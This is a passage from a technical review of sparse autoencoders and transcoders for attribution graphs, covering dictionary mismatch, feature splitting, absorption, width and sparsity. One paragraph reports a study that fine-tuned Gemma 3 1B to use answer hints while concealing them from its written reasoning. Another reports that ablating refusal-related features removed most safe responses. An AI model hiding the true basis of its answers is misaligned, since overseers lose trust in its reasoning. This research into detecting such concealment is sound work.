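Researchers often want to study a chat model using a dictionary trained on its base model, the pretrained version before fine-tuning. Both the text and the model then differ from those used to train the dictionary. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Feature Drift*, using SAEs for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Replacing web text with conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2–3%. The unexplained variance hardly changed for the Qwen2.5 models. Galichin and colleagues think this is because the base models' pretraining data already included many conversations.

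The results of Kissane and colleagues also suggest that the choice of training text matters more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations was better at reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction than one trained on the chat model's activations on Pile text.

Even when a base-model dictionary reconstructs a chat model well, its features may play different roles in the two models. Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of each model and compared the active features on tokens where the activations differed clearly. The two sets had a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5. Some of this turnover may be unimportant, because these SAEs always have 100 active features and small changes can swap the weakest ones. But the change can matter. In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, only 5 of the 64 features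 most associated with harmful requests in the chat model were also in the corresponding list for the base model.

A combination of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, but removing that combination cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a combination of the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. The SAE already had features that could control refusal, but the base model didn't use them that way. So labels based on the base model's activations can be wrong for the chat model, even if the error nodes are small.

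In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions without mentioning the hints in its written reasoning. The fine-tuned model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. When they applied cross-layer transcoders made for the original model to the fine-tuned one, the reconstruction failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two existing features were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model but never in the original. So with transcoders too, fine-tuning can produce activations that no longer fit the dictionary and make some features active in new situations.

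However, reconstruction error was a poor guide to the hidden behavior. Fine-tuning had also changed the format of the answers, and the part of the signal specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change. Large error nodes in a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect changes other than the behavior under study.

One remedy is to continue training the transcoder on the fine-tuned model. Harrasse and colleagues did this with cross-layer transcoders after fine-tuning a multilingual model on Arabic, Chinese or German. Features changed most in the late layers, where most language-specific features are. To attribute such changes to the model's fine-tuning, a researcher would also need to continue training the transcoder on the original model for comparison, because extra training alone can change features.

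*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) keeps the base model's MLP in each layer and adds a sparse transcoder, trained so that the two together reproduce the fine-tuned model. The training loss compares the adapted model's output probabilities and hidden states with those of the fine-tuned model. A bridging term also passes hidden states from one model through the remaining layers of the other and compares the final outputs. The features then only have to describe what fine-tuning changed. They don't explain what the base MLPs compute, which is a drawback for circuit tracing.

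### Text that is unusual for the model

Text that looks ordinary to a researcher can still be unlike anything in the model's pretraining data, which companies often don't publish. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having the model generate the training text from only the marker that begins a document. They trained SAEs on this text and on outside text, with two random seeds for each, and counted the features that matched between seeds at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

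For Pythia 2.8B, a base model, 29% of features matched when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated, compared with 22% for two instruction datasets and 13% for a third. Training on text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%, even though both models had the same pretraining data. For Pythia 1.4B, its own text and two of the instruction datasets all gave about 71%, so training on a model's own text doesn't consistently produce more matches.

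Model-generated text was generally no better than web text by this measure. For Llama 3.2 3B, for example, 18% of features matched with generated text and 22% with either of two web collections. One reason may be that the generated text was less varied. In the sample from Gemma 2B, the first words of the documents covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary.

SAEs trained on generated text also did better on two other tests. Classifiers that used their output were more accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had fewer "fake features", which Cho and colleagues define as features active on more than 10% of random token sequences. A feature that meets this definition isn't necessarily fake, since it could represent something very general.

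These results are all for SAEs. Generated text has another disadvantage for attribution graphs, because it reflects what the model writes, while many prompts of interest come from users. A model writing freely would probably produce very little text like the scrambled request for a password macro.

### How much text, and which parts of it

Matching the training text to the prompt is easier if a small amount of text is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text with SAEs trained on 500 million, across four SAE architectures and three language models. Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to the 500-million-token level, and it was closer with 25 million. Other measures, such as how well a language model could describe the features, didn't improve consistently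 with more data.

The features themselves took much longer to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match the features of each smaller run to those of the 500-million-token run, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as having a counterpart if both matchings paired it with the same feature, and as shared if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

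| SAE type | Training tokens | With a counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens. In the run with 5 million tokens, two thirds of the BatchTopK features had a counterpart in the larger run, but almost none closely matched it. Having a counterpart is weak evidence that two features respond to the same thing. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

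Another run on 500 million tokens might differ from this one, so this run isn't a correct answer that smaller runs should reach. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with more and less data will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, only one set of features minimizes the loss and training finds it. When several dictionaries minimize the loss equally well, more data can't remove the ambiguity. The published percentages may also overstate how much the runs agree. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same initial weights.

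In the SAE study, individual features were still changing at 50 million training tokens. Several of the open cross-layer transcoders were trained on 100 to 300 million tokens, which would have been more than enough for reconstruction in that study. If transcoders follow the same pattern, a good replacement score doesn't mean that a dictionary's features have settled.

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on random samples of tokens with SAEs trained on tokens chosen by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation least like those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, farthest-point sampling raised the average length of the chosen activation vectors by 29%. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well, but automated descriptions of their features were more accurate in 79% of comparisons. In an attribution graph, this would mean larger error nodes but more accurate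 feature labels.

### Transcoders for images and text

For a vision-language model, the training data has to include images as well as text. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B on a curated mixture of 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned images and 72,000 examples of questions about images, the last drawn evenly from 50 collections. These transcoders left less variance unexplained in every layer than transcoders trained on text alone, and the gap was widest in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 34.

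Yang and colleagues tested each set of transcoders on its own kind of data, so this comparison doesn't establish that the mixture improves graphs for image prompts. The MLP outputs for images may be easier to reconstruct than those for text. A fairer test would use the same image prompts for both sets of transcoders.

Yang and colleagues also collected 20 to 100 images related to each image they wanted to trace, but used them to interpret features, not for training. For a picture of a sea otter, 30 more sea otter pictures made it much clearer what the active features responded to. This step required almost no extra computation. When a graph has small error nodes but puzzling features, this step is worth trying before retraining, although it can't supply a feature that the dictionary lacks.

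### Checking the match before trusting the graph

A researcher can detect many mismatches by comparing the prompt with ordinary passages from held-out training text. For each layer and token, the relative reconstruction error is

$$r = \frac{\lVert e^{\ell} \rVert^2}{\lVert y^{\ell} \rVert^2}$$

where $e^{\ell}$ is the part of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ that the transcoder missed. This number should be examined token by token. If 15 tokens have an error of 0.2 and 5 scrambled ones have an error of 0.9, the average is under 0.4, which hides the fact that the graph says almost nothing about the scrambled words.

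The share of influence that starts at error nodes, which is one minus the replacement score of the unpruned graph, shows whether these errors matter for the output. The normal range depends on the dictionary, including its sparsity, so the passage should be compared with others of similar length using the same dictionary. For example, a share of 0.5 is a warning sign if 95 of 100 ordinary passages are below 0.4, but not if half of them are above 0.5. An unusually high number of active features is another warning sign with a JumpReLU transcoder, but not with a TopK transcoder, where the number is fixed.

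For a fine-tuned model, running the same prompt through the base model helps to explain high transcoder error. If the error is high in both models, the text is probably unfamiliar to the transcoder. If it is high only in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning probably changed the activations. Even if the error is low in both, features may have changed roles, so the researcher should also use text similar to the prompt to check what activates the main features in the fine-tuned model.

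If the match is poor, the remaining option is to retrain or fine-tune the transcoder on better-matched text. This doesn't always take a lot of text. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on just 100 million tokens of user instructions, without any answers, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile. Cross-layer transcoders need more resources because training uses activations from every layer. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens, and the stored activations would have taken up about 20 terabytes without compression, which reduced them to about 4.

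### What narrow training text costs

A dictionary trained on one kind of text describes other kinds less well. The conversation SAE explained 74% of the variance on Pile text, compared with 81% for the SAE trained on the Pile. This matters for graphs because even a specialized prompt draws on general knowledge and grammar. A question about a patient's medication may also involve arithmetic or a negation, which a purely medical dictionary might describe poorly. Mixing specialized text into a broad collection should reduce this problem, but more common concepts then take up some of the dictionary's limited number of features, leaving fewer for the specialized ones.

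Very narrow text can also produce features that are too specific. If a large dictionary has only a few concepts to cover, training can lower the sparsity penalty by assigning single features to frequent combinations of those concepts. In the extreme case, training on many copies of the prompt itself could lead the transcoder to memorize it, as happened with the repeated data point in the absolute-value network. The error nodes would shrink, but the graph might show one feature that recognizes the whole prompt instead of the several steps the model goes through. Researchers should therefore keep the prompts they plan to trace, and close copies of them, out of the training text.

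## Choosing the number of features

A wider dictionary has room for rarer concepts, so it leaves less of the MLP output to error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But many of the extra features split concepts that a narrower dictionary already covers, so one node in a graph can become many, or disappear for certain words, even though the model hasn't changed.

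### Why sparsity rewards splitting

Suppose an MLP outputs (1, 0.5) for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and (1, −0.5) for words that begin with a capital "L". The shared 1 represents the letter, and the ±0.5 represents its case. The table compares three dictionaries for these outputs.

| Decoder vectors | Width | Active features per word | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
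| (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the dictionary has room for only one feature for a letter, the best choice is a general feature that is active for both uppercase and lowercase. Separate uppercase and lowercase features remove the error when there is room for two, and still only one is active at a time. Keeping the general feature and adding two for case removes the error equally well, but two features are then active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favors using just the uppercase and lowercase features, even when the dictionary has room for all three.

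*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports this split in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, which had one feature for words starting with "l" and another for words starting with "L". The paper doesn't treat such splits as a serious problem, because both features are easy to identify.

Training for sparsity also favors features for combinations of concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six features can describe every colored shape with two active at a time, but with nine features, one for each combination, only one has to be active. A wide dictionary has room for a "blue square" feature, and then separate "blue" and "square" features may not appear in the graph.

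### The "during" test

Ameisen and colleagues tested how general the features of a large transcoder are by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, whereas a general "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew.

The features become more specific in larger transcoders for the same model, so at least some of their specificity must come from the transcoder. Some may also come from Haiku, if it uses different mechanisms to produce "during" in different contexts.

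Width may not be the only cause of the splitting, though. For Haiku's larger transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues also trained for longer and raised the sparsity penalty, and the average number of active features fell. A tighter limit on active features encourages splitting even at a fixed width.

Splitting also makes it harder to compare graphs from different prompts. If two graphs contain different "during" features, the model may have used two mechanisms, or the transcoder may have divided one mechanism in two. Labels do little to distinguish these cases, but features that promote "during" directly must all write partly in the direction of that token's output vector, so a researcher can group them by their effect on the token's logit.

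### Pruning a graph with split features

Splitting can also change which parts of a graph survive pruning. In an invented example, a graph from a narrow dictionary has one "starts with S" node with 0.40 of the total influence and six other nodes with 0.10 each. With a wider dictionary, the letter node splits into twenty nodes with 0.02 each, while the other six stay the same.

At the standard 80% threshold, pruning keeps the letter node and four of the others in the narrow graph. In the wide graph, it keeps all six others first and reaches the threshold after adding ten of the twenty letter nodes.

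| | Narrow | Wide, pruned first | Wide, grouped first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter influence before pruning | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Letter influence after pruning | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Other nodes kept | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Letter's share of what remains | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The letter seems half as important in the wide graph, which also includes two nodes that the narrow graph leaves out. Grouping the twenty letter nodes before pruning removes both differences. Raising the threshold to 95% helps only partly, because the wide graph then keeps only 17 of the twenty letter nodes, with an influence of 0.34.

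The example assumes that all twenty features are active on the same prompt. A clean split wouldn't cause this distortion, because only one of the resulting features would be active at a time. On the word "lamp", for example, the lowercase feature keeps all the letter's influence. But features do overlap in real graphs. In the graph for "DAG", the supernode for saying "D" as the first letter contains six features, while the one for saying "A" as the second letter contains only one, so pruning individual nodes affects the two groups differently.

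Grouping nodes before pruning takes more work because an unpruned graph has about ten times as many nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces the manual work of making supernodes. Adding up the influence of a supernode's members is correct only if they don't activate one another. Otherwise, the sum counts a path through two members twice.

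### Why sparsity rewards absorption

In a split, specific features replace the general one, whereas in absorption the general feature remains but stops being active on particular words. Chanin and colleagues illustrate absorption with a feature for "starts with S" and the word "short". Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors giving the directions for "starts with S" and "short", respectively. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption.

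| Feature | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| "Short" | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On the word "short", the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The letter feature then has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the word feature an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the sparsity cost isn't the same. If $p_{11}$ is the frequency of "short" and $p_{10}$ the frequency of all other words starting with S, the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) is

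$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Suppose "short" makes up 1% of tokens and other words starting with S make up 4%. The penalty falls from 0.06 without absorption to 0.05 with full absorption, so training pushes $\delta$ toward 1, where the letter feature isn't active on "short".

This proof is for SAEs and ignores the length of the decoder vectors, which the penalty for cross-layer transcoders includes. Absorption makes the word feature's decoder vector longer but still lowers the penalty. With a tanh penalty and $\lambda = c = 1$, absorption reduces the penalty on "short" from $2\tanh(1)$, or about 1.52, to $\tanh(\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.89. The same algebra works for a transcoder as long as the MLP's output for "short" is the sum of an output for the letter and an output for the word.

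### A letter node that disappears

Suppose a model has to name a word's first letter, and a later "say S" feature reads only the letter direction, with a strength of 3. The table shows the edges into this feature.

| Word | Dictionary | Edge from letter feature | Edge from word feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most S words | Either | 3 | 0 |
| "Short" | Without absorption | 3 | 0 |
| "Short" | With absorption | No node | 3 |

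A researcher who traced only "short" with the absorbing dictionary would conclude that the model had memorized this word's first letter, when in fact the model uses the same direction to represent the letter for every word. The researcher couldn't tell from the graph that a node was missing, because the total is still 3, the error is zero, and the graph omits inactive features. Grouping would fix this only if the researcher realized that a feature labeled "short" belongs with the letter features.

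Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector was about a fifth as similar to the direction for starting with S as the S feature's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

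They then tested which part of the word feature mattered. Removing the feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. Once they took the letter direction out of its decoder vector, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The same approach could help with an attribution graph, since a researcher can split a word feature's decoder vector into a part along the letter direction and a remainder, and calculate a separate edge for each.

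#### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of openly available ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. They counted a word as absorbed only if the letter features were completely inactive and a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer, so they probably missed many cases.

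This definition misses partial absorption, which occurs even in their toy models. In one model, a specific concept appeared with a general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The general feature's activation was 1 when its concept appeared alone but 0.67 when both were present. In a graph, the letter node would then remain but look less important than it is.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, revised the measure to include partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed part. The original measure also couldn't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has moved the letter information to another token by then. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the revised measure avoids this problem by calculating each feature's contribution to a letter classifier directly.

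There is less evidence about absorption in transcoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) applied the SAEBench absorption measure to transcoders with skip connections. The transcoders scored 28.6 in layer 10 and 25.0 in layer 14, compared with 36.3 and 33.1 for SAEs, where lower is better. These scores suggest that transcoders also have absorption, but the uncertainties of 13 to 20 points are too large to establish that they have less of it than SAEs.

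### New features and recombined ones

Leask and colleagues also used stitching, their method of moving features between SAEs, to show how much of a wider dictionary is new. They used eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one. On other text, the errors were closer, at 2.70 and 2.23.

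A wider dictionary therefore fills gaps. The larger SAE's other features closely matched features in the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues replaced the matching features with them instead of adding duplicates. On average, this reduced both the error and the number of active features. Some of the replacements resembled two or more of the smaller SAE's features, as a "blue square" feature would resemble separate "blue" and "square" features.

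To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE described each vector with about 4 of its 2,304 features. For example, a rugby feature broke down into parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with "R", among others. Absorption would produce a part like the one for "R". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

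However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Either the wide SAE's features are more than combinations of a small set of parts, or the meta-SAE didn't find all the parts. Both experiments used SAEs rather than transcoders, and the meta-SAE used only decoder vectors, not information about what activates each feature.

### Which features persist across widths

An October 2026 study disputes the view that features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's representations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of basic concepts, which they call atoms. They prove that under certain conditions, an SAE with $m$ features and a suitable number of active features will recover an atom with frequency $p_i$ if

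$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

Here $T(m)$ is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so wider SAEs should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The proof doesn't give a value for $C$, so a researcher can't use it to work out how many features are enough.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the decoder vectors in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Comparing activations instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Features for common concepts were more likely to persist.

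Splitting occurred only at intermediate widths. The table shows how often the best feature for the letter "a" was active on inputs beginning with each of three two-letter combinations.

| SAE width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general feature on most of these inputs. At 131,072, the specific features remained, but the general one was again active on nearly all these inputs. The largest SAEs also had more active features per text, 128 compared with 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features in the smaller SAEs to match, the drop in the general feature's activity disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

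In the "l" example, two case features were enough because the letter and its case always had the same relative strength. If the two strengths vary independently, neither feature fits every word exactly. A general letter feature might then return, because the reduction in error can justify an extra active feature.

This result conflicts less with Leask and colleagues' work than it seems to. Both show that wider SAEs add new features, and Leask and colleagues don't claim that every old feature disappears. Their GPT-2 SAEs had only 35 to 44 active features at every width. If Peng and colleagues are right, that limit could explain many of the combined features. It could also help explain the result of the "during" test, since the number of active features fell as Haiku's transcoders grew.

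But nobody has shown that general features return in transcoders for language models. Those models must represent each token in context, which may involve far more concepts than an embedding of a whole text, so the general features might return only at widths that are too expensive to train. A matching decoder vector also doesn't guarantee that a feature is active on the same inputs. At a width of 2,048, the "a" feature's decoder vector still pointed mostly in the direction of the general feature from the largest SAE, even though the "a" feature was inactive on most of the inputs in the table.

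### Rhymes and addition

The granularity of a transcoder's features can affect how many steps or rules a model seems to use. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs in which a model looks for a rhyme for "bent". Besides features for words ending in "-ent", the graphs contain features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rhyme feature.

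Measuring the original model's activations along these features' directions for many rhymes could help show whether the model represents "-nt" and "-en" separately. It probably does if their strengths vary independently. If they always rise and fall together, a single feature could describe both, and the number of rules in the graph isn't evidence about the model.

Addition is a harder case because there are competing accounts of how models do it. In the graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features that act like entries in a lookup table. One is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" this geometry because training preserves information but not shape.

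The use of lookup features isn't just a matter of width. Suppose a feature receives a separate contribution from each of two digits, so its preactivation $h(x, y)$ is a sum of a term for $x$, a term for $y$ and a constant. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" needs an intermediate step between the digits and itself. If it came directly from the digits and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't equal 5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model's own neurons face the same restriction.

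Sparsity can still hide a circular representation in an attribution graph. Suppose the last digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four features, for the positive and negative halves of the two axes, can describe every digit with an average of 1.8 active. Ten features, one per digit, need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty will favor them if the dictionary is large enough. The circle is still present in the decoder vectors, where neighboring digits have a cosine similarity of 0.81. But a graph for one sum contains only the features for the digits in that sum, so it can't show the circle.

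Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible. Their features represent the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, much as in the trigonometric account. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. They also found important features that don't fit a trigonometric description, such as one for numbers starting with 95. They acknowledge that some of their less important, roughly periodic features may be artifacts of the way the model represents numbers.

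The interventions are evidence that the model has a separate path for the last digit, but they don't show whether it handles digits as ten separate cases or as points on a circle. The same question applies to the narrow features in Goodfire's greater-than graph. Lindsey and colleagues think these features are probably so specific because of sparse training, and that graphs for many years would give a more general picture.

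### Nested dictionaries

Instead of choosing one width, researchers can train several at once. *Position* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, in which small dictionaries sit inside larger ones. For a transcoder, the reconstruction loss would be

$$\sum_j \lVert y - \hat{y}_{m_j} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features alone. The innermost dictionary must reconstruct every output as well as it can by itself, which encourages it to learn general features. The outer ones can add details.

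Nesting the dictionaries increases the loss from absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains the letter feature but not the "short" feature. On "short", absorption of degree $\delta$ leaves the inner dictionary with an error of $1 + \delta^2$ and reduces the L1 penalty by $\lambda\delta$. The total loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the "short" feature absorbs 10% of the letter feature's contribution, whereas without nesting it would absorb all of it. Nesting doesn't limit absorption this way if both features are in the inner dictionary or in the same outer layer.

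*Sparse Transformer*, the study of a language model with interpretable neurons, also tested Matryoshka versions of transcoders and SAEs, and again found that the transcoders matched the neurons better. This supports combining transcoders with nesting, but it doesn't show that nesting reduces splitting or absorption. No one seems to have published a comparison of attribution graphs from nested and ordinary transcoders.

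A nested transcoder also wouldn't make every graph simpler. General and specific features could both be active on a word, so the graph might have more nodes. But the nodes' roles should be easier to tell apart, since the letter node would appear for "short" as well as for other S words. Ameisen and colleagues think some kind of hierarchical dictionary is probably necessary, because researchers need different levels of detail for different questions. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs with enough features, and enough of them active, could reduce the need for one.

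A meta-SAE can add levels after training. If it described the "short" feature as a sum of a letter part and a word part, a researcher could divide that feature's edges between them. But in the work of Leask and colleagues, such parts explained little more than half of the variance, so a large share of many edges would remain unassigned.

### Coverage and generality

Adding features usually improves reconstruction, but with diminishing returns. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, going from 768 to 12,288 features reduced the mean squared error from 2.72 to 1.46. Going from 12,288 to 98,304 reduced it only to 1.14, with the same number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues report large but diminishing gains in replacement and completeness scores as cross-layer transcoders get larger. Individual features also received better automated interpretability ratings in larger transcoders,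 although these transcoders also had more training.

None of these measures directly penalizes splitting. A feature for "during" in one kind of sentence may be easier to describe than a general feature for the word, and it can reconstruct the output just as well. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several. Some evidence also suggests that larger dictionaries are slightly less faithful when researchers perturb the model.

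The best width therefore depends on the question. For a mechanism that should work across many prompts, a narrower transcoder is a good starting point, provided its error nodes don't hide important steps. A prompt about a rare chemical or an obscure person may need a wider transcoder, since a narrow one might have no feature for that subject. A researcher who has both can trace the same prompt with each and group the nodes by the same rule before pruning. A group with similar influence in both graphs is better evidence of the mechanism than the number of nodes in either. If a group appears only in the wide graph, comparing it with the narrow graph's error nodes can show whether it represents something the narrow transcoder missed.

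Stitching is another possible option. Leask and colleagues improved a narrow SAE by adding only the features it lacked, before swapping any of its existing features for more specific ones. Stopping there would keep the general features and fill some of the gaps, but the result would have more active features and a larger error than the full wide SAE. If this also works for transcoders, researchers could get much of a wide transcoder's coverage without splitting the features they already have.

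## Setting sparsity and deciding on skip connections

A transcoder's width is its number of features, and its sparsity setting limits how many are active at once (the L0). A lower L0 gives a smaller graph but leaves more of each MLP's output to error nodes. Some researchers add a skip connection, a linear path from the transcoder's input to its output, which recovers part of what the features miss without activating more of them.

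### What a sparser graph costs

Ameisen and colleagues count L0 as the number of features active on each token in all layers together, so an unpruned graph has about L0 feature nodes per token. A 20-token prompt gives about 2,000 feature nodes at an L0 of 100 and 1,000 at an L0 of 50. The paper's largest transcoders had an L0 of 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with reconstruction errors of 11.5% and 21.7%. The researchers aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early tests at that level gave graphs they could interpret.

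Other projects count active features separately for each layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, including per-layer transcoders with target L0s of 10 and 100. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, a target of 100 per layer corresponds to about 3,400 active features per token across the model.

Errors compound along a path, so the error added by a stricter sparsity setting matters more on longer paths. If 10% of the input to every node comes from error nodes, features and tokens account for 0.9³, or about 0.73, of the influence after three steps. At 15%, they account for about 0.61 after three steps and 0.38 after six. These percentages are shares of influence, which can differ from the reconstruction error because a large error has little influence if no later feature responds to its direction.

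Allowing more active features reduces the error, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B with 5 to 20 active features per layer. The unexplained variance was proportional to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the number of active features per layer, so doubling $k$ reduced it by only about 9%. If the trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 200 times as many active features.

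### Choosing an activation function

The activation function determines which features are active, given their preactivations. Suppose four features have preactivations of −1, 0.2, 1.5 and 3. ReLU keeps the three positive ones, JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 keeps 1.5 and 3, and TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only 3.

Lindsey and colleagues tested all three in the same August 2025 GPT-2 sweep that compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They varied each type's sparsity and measured the replacement scores. GPT-2's activations are unusually large at the first token, so the researchers added an extra token to the start of each prompt and excluded it from the attribution.

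JumpReLU did best for cross-layer transcoders, while JumpReLU and TopK were about equal for per-layer ones. On Llama 3.2 1B, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK performed similarly enough that ease of training can decide the choice. ReLU and JumpReLU need careful tuning of the sparsity penalty. TopK sets L0 directly, but small changes can push a feature past the TopK cutoff.

In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, JumpReLU did much worse at reconstruction. All four transcoders had 32,768 features per layer, and their scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

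| Activation function | L0, all layers | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to its higher L0, which creates more paths for influence through the features. TopK across layers did better than JumpReLU on every measure with 20% fewer active features.

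JumpReLU's poor reconstruction may have more to do with the penalty than with the activation function. Zhuo and colleagues used a quadratic penalty, also found in Gemma Scope 2, with a target $L_0^{*}$:

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^{*}} \left(L_0 - L_0^{*}\right)^2$$

The pressure toward the target weakens as L0 approaches it. When L0 is 10% above the target, the pressure is a tenth as strong as when L0 is twice the target. The run's target was 360 active features, but L0 stalled at 452, and 41% of the features died. Lindsey and colleagues used a tanh penalty on a smaller model, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

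BatchTopK selects features over a whole batch of tokens, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt, so each feature needs a fixed threshold after training. Researchers estimate this threshold from batches where the feature was active. Those batches tend to contain unusually strong activations, so the estimate is too high, especially for rare features. L0 fell from 360 in training to 289 afterward, and unexplained variance rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

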